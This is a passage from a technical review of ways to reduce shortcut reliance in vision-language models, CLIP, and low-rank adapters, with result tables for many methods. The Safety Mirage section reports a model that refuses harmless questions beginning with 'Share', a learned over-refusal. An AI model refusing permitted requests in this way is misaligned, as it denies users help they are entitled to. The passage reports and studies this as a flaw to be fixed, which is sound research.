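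Yang and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions as a sign that models partly rely on shortcuts to answer them. This is plausible, since umbrellas are evidence of rain. But the ordinary questions use photographs, and ten passes through synthetic training images could have lowered accuracy on their own. Training on the synthetic images without the cue would distinguish between the two explanations, and the researchers had already generated those images.

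### Did the models learn a general skill?

Accuracy rose on cases the models had not trained on, so Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a general skill of looking at the whole scene without being distracted. The simpler explanation is that the models learned to reject the most obvious option.

If every question has two or four options, a chance level of 40.7% implies that 78 of the 124 questions have two and 46 have four. A model that always ruled out the tempting option and guessed among the rest would get all of the two-option questions right and a third of the four-option ones, or 75% overall. The fine-tuned models scored 78.4% and 80.0%, so a model could come close to these scores by recognising the tempting option, without having learned anything about looking at scenes.

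The fine-tuned models must still accept the obvious answer to many ordinary questions, because their accuracy on those questions would otherwise have collapsed. Qwen treats ordinary questions differently from those where the shortcut fails. If all questions had two options and fine-tuning just made Qwen reverse the same share of its answers to both kinds, a share of 22% would explain the fall in ordinary accuracy from 81.2% to 67.2%, but it would raise accuracy on the unseen photographs only to 42%. The gain also carried over to real photographs, so Qwen isn't just reacting to the look of generated images.

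It is unclear whether the model has learned to weigh the evidence better or to distrust any option that matches a prominent object. An image of an umbrella in actual rain would help to distinguish the two, because the tempting answer, "rainy", would be correct. A model that weighs the evidence better would choose it, while one that distrusts such options would avoid it. Li and colleagues used this kind of pairing for the car wash. SpuriVerse has no such images, because its versions without the cue leave out the umbrella and keep the sunshine.

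The unseen cases are also similar to the training cases. They come from the same four benchmarks and the same model's errors, and 70% of all cases fall into two categories. Holding out a whole category would be a stricter test. The small size of the test matters less. With about 25 photographs in each split, one answer is worth four points, and Llama's score varied between splits with a standard deviation of nine points. This variation leaves it uncertain whether the synthetic images beat the mixture for Llama, but it is too small to explain a gain of around 40 points.

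### Questions that assume something false

The misleading cue can also be in the question. People seldom ask about an object that isn't there, so a model can learn to treat the mention of an object as evidence that the picture contains it. If asked what colour the ball is in a photograph of a surfing dog with no ball, the model may answer "green". Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do not call this a shortcut in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, but their study is valuable here because it tests three repairs on the same models.

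One dataset was built from photographs with existing questions. GPT-4o-mini replaced an object, attribute or relationship in each question with one that did not fit the picture. A language model then wrote a reply pointing out the mismatch. It was given a text description of the conflict instead of the image, so it could not add visual errors. After human checks, the dataset had 18,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing.

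The first repair was a prompt asking the model to check that the image contains what the question mentions. The second was fine-tuning on 10,000 of the written replies. The third was reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, in which the model wrote its own replies and Llama-3.3-70B gave each one a reward of +1 if it meant the same as the reference and −1 otherwise. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both used adapters.

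The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model treated the false assumption as true. It uses ratings from GPT-4o models. Llama-3.3-70B also rated the answers, but its ratings are a less independent check because it had supplied the reward.

| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
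| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

The prompt takes no work to prepare, but its effect ranged from 17 points better to 19 points worse. Fine-tuning was more consistent and helped every model except InstructBLIP, an older model that tends to reply in a word or two. Reinforcement learning had the lowest error rate throughout but was erratic. Over three runs, the error rate for Qwen2-VL-7B had a standard deviation of five points, compared with less than one for fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, InstructBLIP repeated the same sentences until it reached the length limit. Its error rate still fell, because repetition seldom counts as accepting a false assumption, but its average score for answer quality dropped from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4.

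Reinforcement learning also needs more computation per example, since the model must generate the replies it learns from. By the usual count of operations, a 70-billion-parameter judge adds ten times as much computation per token as running a 7-billion-parameter model. With LLaVA-NeXT, the error rate was 63.9% after 2,000 sampled replies and 28.5% after 10,000, but fell only to 25.6% after 100,000.

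The effect on other abilities depended more on the model than on the training method. Zhang and colleagues ran nine general benchmarks before and after training. Qwen2-VL-7B barely changed on most of them, and LLaVA-1.5 was stable. InstructBLIP lost half its score on one benchmark after fine-tuning and three quarters on two others after reinforcement learning. Losses measured on one model may therefore not apply to another.

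Every question in both the training and the test set contains a false assumption, so a model that answered "the image does not contain that" to everything would score perfectly. Qwen2-VL-7B's stable benchmark scores suggest that it did not go that far, but several of those benchmarks are multiple choice, where this habit would hardly show. The results by type give some reason for concern. After fine-tuning, the model accepted 25% of false assumptions about objects (such as a cat that is not in the image), down from 42%, but 57% of those about relationships (such as a cat being on the table when it is on the floor), down only from 63%. The original, answerable questions already exist, so adding them to both sets would take little work.

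### Unlearning the link between object and background

*Unlearning* means training a model to stop giving certain outputs while keeping the rest of its behaviour. It appeals to teams on a small budget because they only have to mark the unwanted answers instead of writing better ones.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces a method of this kind called PURGE. In its main version, the SpurLens pipeline first finds the strongest cue for each object, such as water for a boat. This divides the images into four groups, with or without a boat and with or without water. Boats without water form the retain set *R*, on which the model should go on saying "yes" when asked whether there is a boat. Water without boats forms the forget set *F*, on which it should stop saying "yes". Training minimises

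−mean over *R* of log *P*(yes) + (2/*β*) × mean over *F* of log(1 + (*P*(yes)/*P*₀(yes))^*β*),

where *P* is the probability under the current model and *P*₀ the probability under the original one. The second term, called negative preference optimisation, pushes the probability of a false "yes" below its original level, and the push weakens as that probability falls. The simpler alternative, gradient ascent, pushes with the same force however far the answer has already fallen, which can wreck a model. With the paper's *β* of 0.1 the weakening is slow: when the false "yes" is a thousand times less likely than before, the push still has two thirds of its initial strength.

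The researchers trained rank-8 adapters and, where the model had one, the small network that passes image features to the language model, using about 16,000 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object also fell, from 41.2% to 11.3%. Training only the adapters lowered that share only to 29.1%, so training the connecting network also helped. On another test, LLaVA mentioned more of the objects that were present, so the drop did not come only from mentioning fewer objects.

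A model could learn a reversed shortcut from this training set, such as that water means "no boat", because the set shows water only without boats and boats only without water. The researchers tested all four groups, including the two they had left out of training. Accuracy on pairs such as boats with water rose from 60% to 83% for LLaVA and from 61% to 72% for Qwen3.5, whereas a reversed shortcut would have lowered it. This is better evidence than SpuriVerse provides, because it includes cases in which the cue suggests the correct answer.

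The baseline scores raise doubts, however. When Hosseini and colleagues tested the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B on COCO photographs, it recognised more than 86% of objects even without the strongest cue. In the PURGE experiments, which also use COCO and the same way of finding cues, it recognised only 62% without the cue and 61% with it. Different choices of images can hardly explain such a gap. POPE, which tests whether models report absent objects, has three levels that are meant to become harder as the misleading cues get stronger, but the unmodified LLaVA scored 67.2%, 70.0% and 77.6%. If shortcuts caused most of its errors, its scores should have fallen from one level to the next. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing another problem, such as the way the models responded to this form of question.

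On MM-SpuBench, PURGE corrected 464 of LLaVA's errors and introduced only 18 new ones. But all the tests in the paper concern hallucination or misleading context, so they don't measure whether the model became worse at reading text or solving problems.

The paper also doesn't show that unlearning takes less computation. Sorting the COCO images took almost 17 hours on two H100 processors, before any training. A simpler version, which blacks out either the object or its background, took less than four and a half hours and cut the caption figure to 20.3%, about 70% of the full improvement. But it lowered LLaVA's score on questions about relationships between objects from 69.6 to 57.2, perhaps because a cut-out object has no other objects around it.

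With yes-or-no questions, using a forget set doesn't even reduce labelling much. Making "yes" less likely makes "no" more likely, so the forget set works much like ordinary training examples labelled "no".

### Refusals triggered by a single word

Unlearning has a clearer advantage when the written answers themselves create the shortcut. Safety fine-tuning usually pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with normal answers. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined one such dataset, in which only harmful requests began with "Share". LLaVA-1.5-7B learned from this data to associate the word with refusal. After training, it refused 4.5% of harmless questions in their original wording and 91.8% when they were reworded to begin with "Share". The same kind of correlation also made its refusals of harmful requests less reliable.

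Their alternative removes the refusals from the training data. For a harmful input *x*, a method called representation misdirection minimises

‖*M*(*x*) − *c* · *v*‖²,

where *M*(*x*) is the model's internal representation at a chosen layer, *v* is a fixed random vector and *c* sets its size. This scrambles what the model computes from harmful inputs. A second part of the loss keeps it working normally on harmless ones. Since no example links an opening word to a refusal, the model has no such link to learn.

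| Model | Harmless questions refused | The same, beginning with "Share" | Accuracy on a general image test (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 0.4% | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuned on refusals | 4.5% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| Representation misdirection | 1.3% | 7.6% | 77.0% |

Some of the shortcut remains, since the refusal rate still rises sixfold, but it is now a minor problem. On three other general tests, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.8 points below the original model's.

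The drawback of unlearning is that users usually get an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of harmful requests, while the unlearned one refused 4.8% and gave an irrelevant answer to 94.0%. Irrelevant answers prevent harm about as well as refusals, but a person who asks something dangerous gets no explanation and may think the product is broken.

A simpler fix is to reword the training questions so that harmful and harmless ones begin with the same words equally often. Chen and colleagues leave this out of their main comparison. It is the same counterfactual editing that works for text, and it would keep the refusals. However, it would fix only the cues that someone had noticed, whereas unlearning does not require knowing which words matter.

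### Subtracting what the context alone predicts

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, tackle cues in text and images together. One of their tasks is to decide whether a post with a picture is sarcastic. In the training data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often accompany sarcasm. For each post, a model masks the parts of the text that carry the meaning and alters the important regions of the image, so that only the context remains. If *p*₀ is the prediction from the full post, *p*_i the one from the image context alone and *p*_t the one from the text context alone, the corrected score is

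*p*₀ − *α p*_i − *β p*_t,

with *α* and *β* chosen on validation data. Suppose that the full post gives sarcasm a probability of 0.6, the text context alone gives it 0.8, *β* is 0.5 and *α* is zero. Sarcasm then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and its absence 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the answer changes.

The correction can also be applied during training, by pairing stripped posts with the wrong label to discourage the model from using the context. But a model that ignored the context would be undecided about a stripped post, whereas this training teaches it to be confidently wrong, which again risks reversing the cue. The researchers limit this risk by using only the stripped inputs that seem to mislead the base model.

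The full system trains three copies of the model: one on normal data, one with stripped images added, and one with stripped texts added. A *router*, a small classifier, selects which copies to use for each post. The table compares the versions for Qwen2-VL-7B. Costs are relative to ordinary fine-tuning and a single answer.

| Version | Training cost | Cost per query | Sarcasm, accuracy | Sentiment, accuracy |
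|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 86.7% | 69.8% |
| Subtraction at the time of use | 1 | 3 | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Stripped posts in training | about 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 70.8% |
| Three copies and a router | about 3 | 3 | 88.4% | 72.1% |

The compute figures per query include only runs of the main model. They exclude preparing the stripped text and image for every new post, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge adds delay.

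Tripling both costs raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one task and 2.3 on the other. Adding the stripped posts to the training data raised it by 1.4 and 1.0 points with no extra cost per query. These accuracies were measured on standard test sets, not on posts chosen so that the cue misleads. They show that the repair doesn't harm ordinary accuracy, but not how much of the shortcut it removed.

The router is the weak part of the system. It sent 499 of the 569 test posts that needed some correction, by the researchers' own criterion, to the uncorrected model. A perfect router would have raised accuracy on sarcasm to 92.4%, but this is unattainable in practice because the criterion for a perfect choice uses the right answer. Only about a tenth of the posts need correcting, and the researchers did not adjust the training for this imbalance. Until a router can find those posts, a team with a limited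 budget would do better to include the stripped examples in ordinary fine-tuning and run one model.

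## Light adaptation of contrastive image-text models

Contrastive image-text models such as CLIP, which supply the image encoder for many LMMs, are much smaller than the LMMs. Most repairs to these contrastive models leave the encoder frozen, so a team can compute each image's vector once and train a small layer on the stored vectors.

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training brings the vectors of matching images and captions together. To classify a photograph, it compares the image vector *v* with a vector *u*ᵢ for each class, computed from a caption such as "a photo of a waterbird". It picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, *v* · *u*ᵢ / (‖*v*‖ ‖*u*ᵢ‖). Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because it takes no training examples for the task. Captions often leave out the background, so if most captioned landbirds stand on land, the vector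 for "a photo of a landbird" can end up close to the vectors for images of land as well as those of landbirds, as Ye, Wang and colleagues explain in *SAGE* (2026). An LMM built on the encoder can inherit such errors, because its language model has no other access to the picture.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear classifier on frozen CLIP vectors without group labels for the training images. Like Just Train Twice, it starts with a model that relies on the shortcut and uses that model's errors to find the examples where the cue misleads. But it deliberately makes this first model worse by removing the evidence it should use.

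The "project" step stacks the caption vectors of the *K* classes as the rows of a matrix *Z* and multiplies each image vector *x* by

Π = *I* − *Z*ᵀ(*ZZ*ᵀ)⁻¹*Z*.

This removes the part of *x* that lies along the captions. A linear classifier trained on what remains has to rely on the background. Zhu and colleagues prove for linear regression that the weight on the cue rises if, after controlling for the remaining features, the cue correlates positively with the removed evidence. This effect is known as omitted-variable bias. On the bird photographs, 44% of the training images this classifier misclassified belonged to the worst group, compared with 24% for Just Train Twice. Each set of errors contained about four fifths of that group.

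The "probe" step splits each class into the images that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong. With two classes, this gives four presumed groups. A new linear classifier learns to predict the group from the full image vector, using ordinary cross-entropy on the adjusted scores

*h*(*x*)_g + τ ln *β*_g,

where *β*_g is the group's share of the training images and τ is close to 1. For a group with 1% of the images, ln *β*_g is −4.6. This handicap forces the classifier to learn higher scores for rare groups, and the scores stay higher when the handicap is dropped after training.

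The "aggregate" step sums the weight vectors of each class's groups into one vector per class, so the final classifier is as fast as any other linear one.

Zhu and colleagues state that the result minimises the average error over groups. This is true if bird and background contribute separately to the scores, because the background's contribution is then the same for both classes and cancels. In general, however, the best rule adds the groups' probabilities, whereas adding scores is equivalent to multiplying those probabilities. For example, if the two waterbird groups have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01 after correction for group size, and the two landbird groups have 0.20 and 0.19, the sums favour "waterbird" (0.61 to 0.39) but the products favour "landbird" (0.006 to 0.038). The main evidence for the method is therefore its results, not this theoretical claim.

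With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the probe has 4,096 trainable parameters, or 0.016% of the 25.6 million that the paper counts for the model. The table gives worst-group and average accuracy for this version. In the third task, cats and dogs, the cue is whether the picture was taken indoors.

| Method | Group labels in training | Birds | Hair colour | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 54.2 / 92.4 | 55.0 / 88.0 | 86.2 / 95.4 |
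| Ordinary linear classifier | No | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 75.4 / 94.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 75.1 / 83.8 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 83.2 / 87.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 73.2 / 83.8 | 80.0 / 92.8 | 83.1 / 88.3 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | No | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 90.8 / 94.7 |

The ordinary linear classifier did far worse on the worst group than the untrained model, so training very few parameters does not prevent reliance on shortcuts.

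Surprisingly, Project-Probe-Aggregate beats two methods that use true group labels, and its loss function seems to be the main reason. With true group labels, the method reached 86.8% on birds, almost 12 points above group DRO. Removing the projection lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on birds and 21 on hair colour. The method still needs some group labels, because the researchers used worst-group accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop training.

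### Naming the cue

Because CLIP compares images with captions, researchers can also describe a cue in words. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) were early to use this to correct shortcut reliance, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*. An object detector lists the objects in the training images, the researchers compare CLIP's accuracy on images with and without each object, and a person decides whether the object is a shortcut or part of the class. CLIP recognised only 30.8% of baby pacifiers in images without a baby, 69 percentage points lower than in images with one.

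The repair trains only the projection layers, which map the two encoders' outputs into the shared space. Extra loss terms pull together the vectors of examples with the same class and cue, and push apart the others. These terms can be applied to image vectors or caption vectors, but only the image version requires a cue label for every image.

On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 23 points higher than with ordinary classifier training for ResNet-50 and 32 points higher for a large vision transformer. But naming the cue accounted for less than a point of each gain. Fine-tuning with CLIP's usual contrastive loss, which doesn't refer to the cue, reached 77.1% for ResNet-50, compared with 77.5% when the cue was named, and 89.7% for the transformer, compared with 90.5%. Naming the cue did make ResNet-50's heat maps, which estimate which parts of an image influenced the answer, overlap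 the birds much better.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *StarFT*, try to stop fine-tuning from creating new shortcuts. They fine-tune both encoders on ImageNet and have a language model suggest phrases such as "in the mountains", which they add to the class captions. A penalty keeps the model's response to these captions close to what it was before:

λ × mean over images of KL(*q̃*ᵢ ‖ *q*ᵢ).

Here *q̃*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the distributions of image *i*'s similarity over the altered captions of the other classes, in the original and the fine-tuned model, and KL measures how far they differ. Worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 25.9% to 40.2%, although the model was not trained on them. Contrastive fine-tuning without the penalty lowered it to 21.5%.

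Again, the wording of the cue contributed little. Average accuracy on four harder variants of ImageNet was 60.6% without the penalty, 63.2% with the penalty on plain captions, 63.8% with random words added and 64.2% with the spurious phrases. Most of the gain came from the penalty, which keeps the model close to the original. The method also updates both encoders on more than a million images, so it is not a light repair.

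*Black Sheep in the Herd* by Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) provides better evidence that the choice of cue matters. In the search stage, called Spurious Attribute Probing, GPT-4V lists the objects in a class's training photographs and separates those that are not part of the class. A linear classifier then predicts the class from each image's similarity to the listed attributes. An object that is not part of the class counts as spurious if its classifier weight is at least that of the weakest genuine feature. For laptops, the spurious objects include a computer mouse and coffee.

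The repair stage, called Spurious Attribute Shielding, uses an image generator to make pictures of each spurious object. During fine-tuning, the model learns to tell these pictures from pictures of the class. With 16 training photographs per class, this raised the accuracy of three fine-tuning methods by 3.1 to 5.5 points on test images without the spurious objects. On the full test sets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4. Accuracy on classes left out of training averaged 74.8% without the extra pictures, 76.2% with the loosest threshold for calling an object spurious, and 77.4% with the threshold described above. Some of the gain therefore depends on picking the right objects.

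Shielding can add little training time. One method took 4 hours 37 minutes to train on ImageNet without shielding and 6 hours 18 minutes with it. Shielding only a tenth of the classes took 4 hours 51 minutes and kept most of the gain.

Some cues are easier to locate in an image than to describe in words. In *RAVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues cut images into regions and group similar regions into clusters. They flag a cluster if its regions are often the part of a misclassified image that best matches the wrong label, then rank the flagged clusters by how much accuracy changes when such a region is present. In one standard CLIP model, they found a cluster of shop signs. The model recognised 79.4% of fast food restaurants with a sign and 31.2% of those without.

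The repair fine-tunes the model with a region-aware loss. For an image *i* with class *y*ᵢ, one of its two parts is

−log [*s*(*R*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / (Σⱼ *s*(*R*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) + *P*)],

where *R*ᵢ contains the regions outside the suspect cluster and *s* grows exponentially with the similarity between the class name and the best-matching region. *P* penalises similarity between the suspect regions and the classes they accompany. The model can lower this loss by matching "butterfly" to the butterfly, but not by matching it to the flower underneath.

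To test the search, Varma and colleagues fine-tuned 654 models, each on data with a planted correlation, and checked that each had learned the shortcut. On average, 61.8% of the ten highest-ranked regions showed the planted cue, compared with 21.2% in a random ranking. However, the researchers supplied the correct region boundaries, which a team would not normally have.

The RaVL paper reports repair results only for cases where the search had worked. In the 106 most successful of these, worst-group accuracy averaged 31.0% with standard fine-tuning, 37.7% with upsampling and 40.8% with RaVL. The reported 8.2% improvement is relative to upsampling and equals 3.1 percentage points. Average accuracy also rose, from 64.6% with standard fine-tuning to 70.2% with RaVL, but on average the repaired models still misclassified most of the examples in their worst group.

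### Correcting the comparison without training

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) uses captions about a spurious cue, such as a water background, to find the cue's direction in the shared image-text space. It then shifts each image vector along that direction to reduce the cue's influence. One version must be given the cue in every test image, while the other infers it.

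SAGE requires no knowledge of the cue. For each image, Ye and colleagues try 80 caption templates and use the one with the largest separation score,

σ = max over *i* of cos(*v*, *u*ᵢ) − min over *i* of cos(*v*, *u*ᵢ).

SAGE adds little computation because the encoder processes the image only once and the caption vectors can be reused. The method is based on the idea that a shortcut brings the scores of the right and wrong classes close together. But a strong shortcut could also put the wrong class far ahead, and σ would be just as large. The results are mixed. On birds, the large vision transformer's worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with SAGE, up from 33.3% with averaging over all 80 templates. With ResNet-50, SAGE scored 41.3%, below the 48.4% from averaging.

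In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare each image with a caption for every group, such as a waterbird on land. They divide each similarity by a measure of how unusual the image is among reference images of that group. For the bird images, they use 56 reference images for each of the four groups.

The next table compares these methods with trained ones on the large vision transformer (ViT-L/14), again giving worst-group accuracy and average accuracy.

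| Method | Figures from | Birds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Zhu and colleagues | 26.5 / 88.2 | 27.0 / 85.9 |
| Zero-shot | Ye and colleagues | 27.6 / 88.6 | 74.0 / 80.5 |
| SAGE | Ye and colleagues | 47.8 / 90.2 | 83.9 / 85.7 |
| Shifted vectors, cue inferred | Ye and colleagues | 39.1 / 87.6 | 83.5 / 88.2 |
| Shifted vectors, cue inferred | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 61.6 / 79.0 | 82.0 / 84.3 |
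| Shifted vectors, cue known | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 78.8 / 84.1 | 84.6 / 86.2 |
| Density-aware translation | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 83.3 / 89.6 | 84.9 / 86.5 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Zhu and colleagues | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | Zhu and colleagues | 89.7 / 97.8 | 85.6 / 90.8 |
| Spurious Attribute Shielding | Tian and colleagues | 89.7 / 96.3 | 87.4 / 91.1 |
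| Cue named in the loss (2023) | Yang and colleagues | 90.5 / 96.9 | not tested |

Tian and colleagues don't name the encoder for these figures, but their baselines match those of Zhu and colleagues. The 2023 result is for a version of the transformer that takes larger images.

Comparisons between papers are unreliable. The untrained model's worst-group accuracy on hair colour is 27.0% in one paper and 74.0% in another, probably because the captions differ, so a team should try rewording its captions before attempting any repair. The two figures for shifted vectors with an inferred cue also differ by 22 points on birds.

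Training still gives the best results on birds, where every trained method in the table reached at least 87%. The closest alternative to training, density-aware translation, needs 224 reference images with group labels. A team with those images could also try fitting a new final layer to them, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues don't include that comparison.

### From classification to LMMs

Most of these tests are classification tasks with one known cue, whereas SpuriVerse has 124 different correlations. The bird photographs were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Results were much weaker on FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 classes and five spurious attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 18.1% for zero-shot classification, 20.2% for shifted vectors with a known cue and 27.8% for density-aware translation. Density-aware translation scored 18.6% with inferred groups, so nearly all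 of its gain depended on group labels.

Few of these repairs could carry over to an LMM. LMMs usually take the encoder's vectors for individual image patches, from before the projection into the shared space. A new linear classifier, a retrained projection, a different caption or a rescaled similarity leaves those vectors unchanged. StarFT changes the encoder, and RaVL trains on the vectors of image regions, so they are more promising candidates. However, the main experiments in these papers test only classification, not an LMM built on a repaired encoder.

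A team trying this would probably have to retrain the network that connects the encoder to the language model, since that network was trained on the encoder's old vectors. The team could then run SpurLens on the LMM with each encoder and compare the gaps. Training an adapter and the connecting network inside the LMM, as in PURGE, has the advantage that researchers have measured its effect on the LMM's own answers.

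## How the rank of an adapter affects shortcuts

Most methods for reducing a large model's shortcut reliance with limited compute involve training an adapter. If a small adapter has enough capacity to learn the shortcut but not the task, using one to save compute makes the model rely more on the shortcut.

An adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, which has 16.8 million entries, the adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers at rank 1, 131,072 at rank 16 and 524,288 at rank 64. At rank 1, the adapter can respond to only one direction in the layer's input and add only one direction to the layer's output. Each additional rank adds one more input direction and one more output direction.

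### One stray token

Text from the web often contains leftover markup, dates and place names. If a scraper keeps the posting date on one site's reviews but not on another's, and the first site's reviews are mostly positive, a date predicts the label. Mateos Salles and colleagues imitated this by inserting dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class. The dates varied from text to text, so a model could learn to react to dates in general. The main experiments used adapters of rank 1, 16, 32 and 64 on five models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and the results tables include a sixth model. The four datasets covered film reviews, financial news, common-sense questions and short biographies.

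In the simplest test, every training review of one class contained one date, and the adapter had rank 64. A date was then added to all 25,000 test reviews, half of which are positive.

| Reviews with a date in training | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Negative | 24,686 | 314 |
| Positive | 512 | 24,488 |

One token thus decided about 98% of the predictions, whatever the review said.

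### Why the effect of rank seems to reverse

To compare ranks, the researchers inserted tokens into only half of the texts in one class. They measured each model's reliance on these tokens as the difference between its accuracy on clean texts and on texts marked the same way as in training. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for a 335-million-parameter model on film reviews.

| Rank | One date | One country | One HTML tag | 10% dates | 10% countries | 10% HTML tags |
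|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 11.54 | 8.25 | 9.91 |
| 16 | 4.07 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 4.72 |
| 32 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.54 |
| 64 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.26 |

With one token per text, a higher rank increased reliance on country names and HTML tags, but not on dates. When tokens made up 10% of the text, a higher rank reduced reliance on all three. This second pattern was less consistent across the other models and datasets, with reliance lower at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of 21 combinations.

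This measure differs from the group gap because the token in the marked texts always points to the right answer. Its maximum is also low. If half of one of *K* classes carries the token, and the model gets a share *a* of that class right without it, the token can raise balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) by at most (1 − *a*)/(2*K*). With five classes, that is 10 points when *a* is zero. On the common-sense questions, which have five answer classes, the three smallest models scored between 9.0 and 10.0 points on this measure at every rank, so they got almost none of the unmarked questions in that class right.

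In contrast, a model that already gets 96% of unmarked positive reviews right can gain at most one point, even if it always follows the token. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3's scores of 0.8 to 1.0 on film reviews are therefore weak evidence that it resists the shortcut. Size alone did not protect models either, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 12.3, which means it got at most 51% of the unmarked positive reviews right.

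Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, proposes an explanation for the reversal but stresses that it is not a proof. If training favours a direction *v*, the part of it that fits into the space of *r* directions open to the adapter has length

*a*_v(*r*) = ‖*P*_r *v*‖,

where *P*_r is the projection onto the space. A stray token has nearly the same effect on every text that contains it, so one direction is enough to capture it. The real task needs many directions, so more of it fits as the rank grows. According to this theory, a model trained with one token per text can lower its loss almost as far as possible by following the token, and extra directions only make the shortcut cleaner. With many tokens, the model learns the shortcut so early that it soon stops driving the training. The remaining loss then trains the extra directions on the task.

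The explanation of the single-token case is weak. If one direction captures the token, a higher rank can add little. In both settings, relying on the token also cannot bring the loss close to its minimum, because half of the texts in the marked class don't contain it.

A simpler explanation is that the low-rank adapters had not finished learning. When shortcut tokens make up a tenth of the text, a rank-1 adapter may learn them first and still do the task poorly when training ends. A single shortcut token in a long review is harder to find, so the adapter may learn the task and miss the token. A rank-64 adapter learns both, which would explain why the results in the table converge at high rank.

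Results from longer training support this. With 10% dates, the smallest model's score at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. At rank 64, it fell from 7.0 to 4.3 after 5,000 steps and was still 4.3 after 30,000, so the difference between the ranks shrank from 13 points to 1. Low ranks can also underfit without any planted token. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026), test accuracy on MNLI rose from 60.4% at rank 1 to 66.9% at rank 512, and training loss fell.

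To separate the two explanations, one could train adapters of every rank until they do equally well on unmarked texts, then add the token to texts of the wrong class. If the token's effect still differed by rank, unfinished learning could not be the reason. One could also vary the share of marked texts separately from the number of tokens in each, and measure whether the token's gradients line up along one direction.

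Rank mattered less for images. Mateos Salles trained CLIP's image encoder to classify small photographs into ten classes, each with its own patch. When half of the training images had a patch, accuracy was 1.5 to 1.9 points higher on test images with the patch than on those without it, with no clear trend by rank. When every training image had a patch, the difference was at least 77 points at every rank. Training the full CLIP model with its contrastive loss usually kept the difference below 0.1 points. This may be because the captions never mention the patch, but the experiment covers only one model and one simple dataset.

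### Finding and removing stray tokens

A model that relies on a stray token may give it unusual attention weight. For attention weights *p*ᵢ over the tokens of a text, the entropy −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ falls when a few tokens receive most of the weight. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that entropy for marked texts was always below 95% of the entropy for the unmarked class, and suggest treating entropy below this threshold as a warning sign.

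The printed examples, with ratios of 87% to 94%, only weakly support the threshold. They all compare the same two reviews, using one attention head of the smallest model, and the unmarked review is much longer (roughly 320 tokens against 190). Attention over *n* tokens has a maximum entropy of log₂ *n*, so perfectly even attention on both reviews would already give a ratio of about 91%. Comparing the same text with and without the suspected token would be a better test.

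Grammar correctors do little to remove shortcut tokens. The researchers planted names and figures such as "$5" in film reviews and ran two correctors, separately and together. Between 69.5% and 95.1% of the tokens remained, probably because a name is not an error for these tools to fix. Paraphrasing removes more but still leaves many names, as described earlier.

Counting tokens takes fewer resources and can serve as a first check. In the original datasets, almost no token that appeared at least 50 times came close to determining the label, so a strong artefact should stand out. All dates have to count as one token, all country names as another, and all HTML tags as a third, because a particular date may occur only once.

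### Low ranks and minority groups

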